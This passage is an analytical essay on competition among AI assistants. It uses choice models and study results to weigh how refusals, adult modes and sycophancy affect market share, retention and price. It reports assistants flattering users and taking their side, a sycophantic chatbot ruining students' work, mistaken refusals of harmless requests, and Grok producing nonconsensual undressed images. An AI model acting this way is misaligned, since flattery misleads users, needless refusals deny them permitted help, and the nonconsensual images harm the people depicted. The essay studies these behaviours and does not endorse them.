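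Some evidence suggests that fewer mistaken refusals would satisfy many users. Lee and colleagues report that when members of the forum listed what they wanted from a future Gemma model, they asked Google to relax overly strict filters, which is a smaller request than removing them. Many of the refusals in Pasch's Arena data also concerned harmless or ambiguous requests. Among the few PRISM participants who mentioned limits on what AI may say, most wanted them. But PRISM and Arena users may differ from people who seek out uncensored models.

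A direct test would offer people whose request an assistant has just refused two models with the same ability, price and privacy, one that refuses only clearly harmful requests and one that refuses nothing. An easier check would be for a service that hosts both mainstream and uncensored models to send a sample of the requests made to its uncensored models to a mainstream one as well, with customers' permission. If the mainstream model answered most of them, few customers would be relying on the absence of limits, though some might still value knowing that the model won't refuse.

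### Adult modes in mainstream assistants

OpenAI has planned to allow more sexual content in ChatGPT but has not done so. In October 2025 Altman announced "erotica for verified adults". Shrivastava (2026) reports in *OpenAI reportedly delays release of 'Adult mode' in ChatGPT again* that the company aimed to launch it in December, then postponed it while it worked on the main product. In January 2026 OpenAI introduced a system that predicts whether an account belongs to a minor.

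On 9 March OpenAI explained another delay to ChatGPT's adult mode by citing work that is "a higher priority for more users right now", according to Android Authority's *OpenAI has some bad news for ChatGPT's horniest users* (2026). Later that month it put the mode on indefinite hold as it turned towards business products, Thubron reports in *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* (2026). In September the mode still had no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). OpenAI has since tightened controls, announcing new tools against child sexual abuse material in November, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026).

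The March statement implies that OpenAI expected other improvements to matter to more people. But the hold is weak evidence that few adults wanted the feature, because OpenAI published no figures on demand and had other reasons to hesitate. Tangermann's *Details Emerge About OpenAI's "Adult Mode"* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the age-prediction system had been classifying 12% of minors as adults. Company advisers worried about emotional attachment and compulsive use, and investors were also uneasy.

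Elon Musk's company xAI gave Grok looser limits than ChatGPT and a mode called "Spicy". Users prompted Grok to undress real people in photographs, many of them women who had not consented, and some images appeared to show minors. Thubron reports that the controversy led to bans in some regions and forced xAI to make changes. Three teenagers, two of them minors, also sued the company in March 2026.

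None of these reports gives the number of people who use Spicy mode or chose Grok because of it. The large number of images on X, Musk's social network, doesn't show this either, because a small group can post thousands of pictures and many people may have joined a trend without using Grok for anything else. Estimating demand for adult content would require xAI to publish how many adults use the mode regularly, with consensual fiction counted separately from images of real people, since a company could offer the first without allowing the second.

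## Whether assistants that sometimes refuse can compete for customers

Even if few people want a model that refuses nothing, an assistant that refuses some requests could lose customers to a rival that refuses fewer. How many it loses depends on how often it refuses, how much users mind and what else it offers them. A choice model combines these factors. In a simple version, a user's value for an assistant is

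v = q − λ × s

Here q is the assistant's quality, s is the share of her prompts that it refuses, and λ is the penalty she attaches to refusals. The chance that she picks assistant A over assistant B is

P(A) = exp(v_A) / (exp(v_A) + exp(v_B))

This is the formula behind Arena's scores, applied to whole assistants instead of single replies.

Suppose A and B are equally good, B never refuses, and the penalty is 2. If A refuses 3% of prompts, its value is 0.06 lower than B's, and it keeps about 48.5% of these users. If it refuses half their prompts, its value is 1 lower, and it keeps about 27%.

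A penalty of 2 is close to what Arena votes imply. In Pasch's data, ethical refusals won 14% of the votes that weren't ties, which corresponds to a penalty of about 1.8 in the formula. The penalty relative to a full answer is probably larger, because some of the competing replies were also refusals.

Higher quality can make up for refusals. Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, used about 85,000 Arena votes to estimate how much voters value features of a model and its replies. A ten-point lead on a 100-point index of benchmark scores raised a model's value by 0.341. The table applies that figure to the example.

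| Share of prompts A refuses | A's share of users, equal quality | A's share of users, ten-point lead |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 48.5% | 57% |
| 10% | 45% | 54% |
| 50% | 27% | 34% |

With a ten-point lead, A could refuse up to 17% of prompts and still attract at least half the users. To attract half while refusing half of all prompts, it would need a lead of 29 points, almost twice the standard deviation among the models Caoui studied. A lead may also be short-lived. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, a study of how developers and businesses use models, reports that the leading models are frequently replaced.

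An average refusal rate can hide large losses among particular users. In *An Export We Don't Want*, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested how models respond to requests for politically critical material. The models refused 34% of requests about countries that restrict such speech and 14% of requests about freer countries. With a penalty of 2, an assistant competing with one that never refused would keep 34% of the people who made only the first kind of request and 43% of those who made only the second. If these two groups were a small part of its audience, its total share would barely change.

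### Estimating market shares from votes

Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, estimated a more detailed model from Arena votes. It covers which reply a user prefers and whether she makes a risky request at all, since the prospect of a refusal can affect both. They then analysed how moderation policies change the market shares of open-source and proprietary models.

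One study found that proprietary models gave better replies and had larger market shares, although they refused more often. Their refusals made the market less concentrated, because weaker open-source models could compete for risky prompts. Requiring every model to follow the same moderation policy could therefore strengthen the proprietary companies.

Suppose a proprietary model's quality is 1 higher than an open model's, and the penalty for refusals is again 2. On safe prompts, which neither model refuses, the proprietary model gets 73% of users. If it refuses half of all risky prompts and the open model refuses none, the refusals cancel its quality lead, and each model gets half of the users who send risky prompts. If a regulator made both models refuse half of the risky prompts, the proprietary model would get 73% of those users too.

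In this example, a shared rule that allowed everything would produce the same market shares as a strict one, because the shares depend only on how much the assistants differ in what they refuse. But the strict rule would leave more people without an answer, and some of them might stop using AI for those tasks.

*Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024), a theoretical paper, reaches a compatible conclusion. It finds that new competitors can enter the market more easily when companies have to balance safety against performance. Both works suggest that a market leader can refuse some requests and keep its lead, but its refusals leave room for rivals.

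The simulated market shares still assume that people choose an assistant the way they vote. Caoui points out that Arena users pay nothing and lose nothing by switching. Arena also leaves out the advantage of being bundled with other services, as Gemini is with Google's search and email. Someone with two years of saved conversations, or an assistant built into her email, may put up with a refusal that would have lost a vote. In these respects, votes probably exaggerate how many customers refusals drive away.

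They could also understate it. A single vote is a noisy judgment, and someone who has used two assistants for months can compare them more accurately. If she tried both on 100 prompts and the random errors in her judgments were independent, averaging would make the noise ten times smaller. The same gap of 0.06 would then leave the refusing assistant with a little over a third of users, instead of 48.5%. Few people compare assistants so carefully, but a small average disadvantage can strongly affect the choices of those who do.

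Refusals lose an assistant less business when people use several assistants. Caoui compares two extremes, one in which users pick the best assistant for each prompt and one in which they commit to a single company. An assistant that refused half of all prompts would keep 27% of users if they had to commit. If they could choose each time, it would get half of the prompts it answers and 12% of those it refuses, or 31% overall. It would get some of the prompts it refuses because choices in Caoui's model are partly random. If it refused only 3% of prompts, its share would be almost the same in both cases.

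### What different customers pay for

Most consumers pay nothing for AI assistants. Caoui cites a 2025 Financial Times report that only about 5% of ChatGPT users had a subscription. A free user who gets a refusal can ask a second free assistant the same question and return to the first one the next day. Even if she never comes back, the first assistant's company loses little revenue, unless it earns money from advertising or hoped to sell her a subscription.

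Consumers value different things in different tasks. Caoui estimates that the benefit people get from AI models grew by 38% to 54% between July 2024 and July 2025. More capable models accounted for 71% of the gain in coding, while tone, readability and formatting accounted for at least 44% of the gain in practical guidance. A company that sells mainly to programmers can therefore rely more on its model's ability, but one that sells everyday advice has to take more care with how its assistant's objections sound.

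Arena voters also penalised a negative tone, as in "this is a terrible idea". In Caoui's main estimates, a negative tone lowered a reply's value by 0.337 compared with a neutral one, almost exactly enough to cancel a ten-point lead in ability. This result is uncertain because the effect was close to zero in simpler versions of the model, which did not let preferences vary with the prompt, and because only about 2% of replies had a negative tone.

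People also differed in the tone they preferred. Taken at face value, Caoui's figures for this variation imply that about one voter in five prefers a negative tone to a neutral one. The margin of error is wide, but the figure suggests that there is some demand for blunt criticism.

Tentative replies, including ones that say "I don't know", lost 0.215. If a company made its assistant always sound unsure in order to be candid about its limits, it would need a lead of about six points to compensate. It could avoid most of that loss by having the assistant express doubt only when there is a reason to.

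Developers and businesses often buy access to a model through an API, which lets their own software send it requests. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* used data from Microsoft's cloud service Azure and from OpenRouter, and found that open-source models cost 90% less than proprietary models of the same intelligence. Yet Caoui reports that Nagle and Yue (2025) found that proprietary models dominate on OpenRouter, and that users continue to choose them even when an open model is cheaper and performs better.

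These buyers evidently pay for something other than benchmark scores. It could be reliability, technical support, legal protection or a familiar name, but usage data can't show which. They are unlikely to be paying for fewer refusals, because Kireyev and Vitorino found that proprietary models refuse more. Many business requests may be too ordinary for refusals to matter.

When a model refuses a request, its provider may also lose only that request and not the whole customer. In *One LLM to Rule Them All*, a podcast recorded in May 2025, Benzel and Fradkin discuss how apps often use several models at once. Caoui also reports that most firms send the vast majority of their requests to one model, which seems to conflict with this. Both can be true if firms keep a second model for particular jobs or as a backup. An app could then send the second model whatever the first one refuses.

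Kireyev notes that businesses that offer an assistant to their own customers usually can't adjust how often the underlying model refuses. They could switch providers, but that would also change the assistant's ability, style, speed and cost. Their choice of provider is therefore weak evidence of what they think about refusals.

Businesses that offer assistants to their customers have reasons to want both more refusals and fewer. A customer who gets a refusal may leave, but a harmful or embarrassing answer appears under the business's own name. A bank with an assistant in its app would probably want it to decline requests for stock tips the same way every time. It might be much less keen on an assistant that told customers the bank's loans were a bad deal.

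Being willing to pay for an assistant that refuses some requests is different from being willing to pay for one that is candid. Contracts would be better evidence of either than usage figures. If businesses paid extra for guaranteed consistent refusals but not for accurate criticism, they would be buying predictability. An engineering firm that used an assistant to check its designs might pay for criticism, because it would bear the cost of any error the assistant let pass.

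AI companies already vary how strict they are. Feldmann and Gosain (2026) tested sensitive statements on ChatGPT and Gemini and found that both moderated more on their public websites than through the APIs developers use. This fits a strategy of giving different customers different limits, though it doesn't show that developers asked for looser ones. The companies may expect developers to add their own filters.

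Advertisers are another group of customers, and an assistant that depended on advertising might become more agreeable about users' opinions and more cautious about their requests. Advertisers pay for people's attention, which gives a company a reason to keep users chatting, perhaps by flattering them. But they also tend to avoid placing advertisements beside offensive material.

### What companies' records show

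Anthropic has published principles that allow Claude to disagree with users and decline requests, and its revenue has grown fast. This shows that a company can grow with such principles, but not that they helped it grow. Many customers use Claude for programming, where ability matters most and there is seldom a reason to refuse. Claude's sales also depend on its price and on which companies distribute it. To know how much the principles raised or lowered revenue, we would need to know how well a more permissive Claude would have sold.

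A company's published principles are also a poor measure of how its assistant behaves. Anthropic reported that Claude was more often sycophantic when users argued with it, so its customers weren't getting a consistently candid assistant.

In Caoui's data, newer models from OpenAI, Google and Meta increasingly used upbeat language such as "That's a great question!" from 2024 to mid-2025, while Anthropic's models changed little. Anthropic may have been able to avoid the trend without losing customers because of who those customers were. Voters cared little about a positive tone in coding, and in some cases slightly disliked it.

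Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon is also weak evidence about what people want from an assistant. A consumer could admire the company for standing up to the government and still be annoyed when Claude refuses her own request. A surge in downloads during the dispute would reflect curiosity as well as support. A better test is whether people who joined then kept using Claude as long as those who joined in an ordinary month.

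TechRadar's *Swearing at ChatGPT or Claude?* reports that Anthropic has also prohibited "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models since 12 November 2026. Anthropic says the rule applies only to extreme cases, in which users are repeatedly cruel for no discernible purpose. It does not cover ordinary frustration, disagreement, dark fiction or research. Claude will enforce it mainly by ending conversations.

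Few customers should encounter this rule, so any commercial effect will probably come from publicity. People who think the rule is principled may like Anthropic more, while others may find it absurd that a company protects software from insults.

TechRadar also cites a report by the AI platform Searchable, which found that one in three American chatbot users had sworn at or insulted a chatbot. The most common trigger, at 19%, was that the chatbot hadn't done what they asked, which could include technical failures as well as refusals. People who complained politely got their problem solved in the next reply 35% of the time, compared with 24% for those who swore. This doesn't show that politeness works better, because people may swear more when a problem is hard to solve.

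xAI and Character.AI are more permissive, but their records don't show how many customers they gained from looser limits, and both companies faced lawsuits.

These cases suggest that a permissive assistant can cost its company money in ways other than losing users. In a market of a million people who each pay $20 a month, the assistant that refuses 3% of prompts would lose about 15,000 customers, or $300,000 a month. Answering those prompts would be profitable only if the extra lawsuits, bans and lost business clients cost less than that. A small company with little to lose might be more willing to accept the risk than a large one.

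### The case for a race towards agreement

Users reward agreement immediately, and companies can see this in votes and return rates within days. The harm from bad advice appears later and sometimes affects people other than the user. A company that makes its assistant more candid might therefore lose customers before anyone notices the benefit.

Suppose agreeing more would raise an assistant's value to users by 0.2. If one of two equal companies made the change, it would get 55% of the market. Its rival would then have a reason to do the same. If it did, each company would be back to 50%, and all their customers would have a more agreeable assistant.

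There are some signs of such a trend. In Caoui's data, the share of replies with a positive tone rose from 12% in mid-2024 to 18% in mid-2025. Caoui also quotes OpenAI's announcement that GPT-5.1 Instant was "warmer by default and more conversational". But a company can make its assistant friendlier without having it endorse bad plans.

Some companies' safety frameworks also let them weaken their safeguards if a competitor has released a similarly capable model with weaker ones, according to GovAI's policy brief *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*. The companies reason that one more such model would add little risk.

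A company that follows such a provision can loosen its limits to match its laxest rival, but the provision gives it no reason to loosen them further. One reckless competitor could still lower the standard for everyone. The frameworks show that some companies have planned for competition to affect their limits, but they concern the risks of the most advanced models, so they don't show that companies treat everyday refusals the same way.

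The argument is stronger for refusals of harmless requests than for refusals in general. If an assistant refuses a safe question that a rival answers, its company loses customers and nobody is safer. Competition to reduce these mistakes would help users. But a company that looks only at lost customers can't tell a mistaken refusal from a justified one.

### Trust, reputation and segmentation

Users may also want agreement only up to a point. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested this in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* with 1,500 participants, who each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give away. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then chatted with a standard AI model or a more sycophantic version, or decided without a chat.

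The standard model was already sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the participant's leaning than one that didn't. For the more sycophantic version, the gap was 59 points.

After each decision, participants rated how useful and enjoyable the chatbot was and chose whether to use it again, a choice that had real consequences. They found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. They also seemed less willing to use it again, but the evidence for that was weaker (p < 0.10).

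This is more relevant to competition than a rating alone, because participants' choices affected which chatbot they got. It also fits Naveed and Fain's finding that making an already agreeable model more sycophantic did not raise its ratings. Conlon and Schwardmann's result suggests that competition would make assistants more agreeable only up to a point, possibly close to their current level. But the study did not include a version less sycophantic than the standard one, so it doesn't show that customers would pay for more pushback.

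Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. On average, these were about as sycophantic as their standard model, with no clear upward trend over time. In Caoui's data, replies became more cheerful over time. Both can be true because an assistant can call a question great and still give balanced arguments. Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment is better evidence than Caoui's data about whether assistants are taking users' side more often.

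A company with a candid assistant could gain an advantage through trust if users learned which assistant had been right. But the students in the debugging experiment mostly didn't notice that a sycophantic chatbot was ruining their work. Customers also have less reason to leave an agreeable assistant if it still gives useful information, and Conlon and Schwardmann's results suggest that it can. Even their standard sycophantic model improved accuracy on tasks with a correct answer, and on average it moved people away from their initial leanings.

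Users can learn through an assistant's reputation about problems they wouldn't notice themselves. A business client that hears about a serious mistake may check its own assistant, and journalists or testers can compare products in ways that most users never will. But this protects customers mainly against spectacular failures. If an assistant overlooks a bad forecast for the woman with the meal-delivery plan, the mistake is unlikely to make the news.

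The best commercial argument for candour may be that customers want different things. When people in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues chose between three assistants, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one and at least a fifth picked the challenging one. Suppose three companies already sell sycophantic assistants and a fourth enters the market. If it also sold a sycophantic assistant and the four companies split those customers equally, it would get less than 14% of the market. It would do better with a challenging assistant, even though most people don't want one.

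That calculation assumes that the challenging assistant is equally good in other ways and that people can find it. Users may not know which assistant will challenge them until they have used it for some time, and many will take whichever comes with their phone or job. A company with several products could also serve both groups itself by offering a setting for how much the assistant challenges users.

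*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) argues formally that competition between AI providers can give users nearly optimal outcomes under ideal conditions. Its main assumption is, roughly, that some combination of the providers' aims comes close to what the user needs. This could hold if different assistants have different biases, since a user who consults several can play them off against each other. It would fail if every provider profited from the same kind of flattery, because no combination of them would then correct the user.

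On this evidence, competition seems more likely to keep assistants moderately agreeable than to push them to either extreme. Extra sycophancy appears to bring in few customers, but a much stricter assistant would probably lose some. With refusals, there is no obvious point at which users stop preferring fewer, but most people meet so few that a good assistant can make the justified ones and still compete.

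### Predictions about retention and price

The arguments can be tested because they predict different things about how long customers stay and what they will pay.

| Argument | Retention | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Race towards agreement | The more agreeable assistant keeps more customers from the start | The candid assistant has to charge less |
| Trust and reputation | The agreeable assistant does better at first, then loses people who discover its mistakes | The candid assistant can charge more where mistakes are costly |
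| Segmentation | Each assistant keeps the people who prefer it | Prices depend on what each group can pay |

The second row shows why a short trial could mislead a company. Suppose an agreeable assistant keeps 96% of its customers each month for three months, then 92% a month as people discover its mistakes, while a candid one keeps 94% every month. If each started with 1,000 customers, the agreeable assistant would have 885 after three months and the candid one 831. A company that stopped the trial then would choose the agreeable assistant, even though the candid one would have more customers after a year (476 compared with 418).

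For price, the choice model needs one more term:

v = q − λ × s − α × p

Here p is the monthly price and α is how much each extra dollar lowers the user's value for the assistant. An assistant that refuses a share s of prompts can make up for it by charging λ × s / α less than an equally good rival. If λ is 2 and α is 0.05, refusing 3% of prompts requires a discount of $1.20 a month. Refusing half of them requires a discount of $20, which would make a $20 assistant free. The value of α is invented, and it can't be estimated from Arena votes because the site is free.

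A company could estimate how candour affects demand by randomly assigning new subscribers different prices and more or less candid versions of the same model, then recording who renews over the next year. This would separate the effect of candour from those of ability and brand, which the records of Anthropic and its rivals can't do.

Refusals are harder to test this way. Kireyev points out that a company would have to deliberately answer risky prompts it would normally refuse, which raises ethical problems. The company could avoid most of these problems by varying only its replies to harmless prompts that its assistant now refuses by mistake. That would show how many customers the company could win back without relaxing any limit it has good reason to keep.
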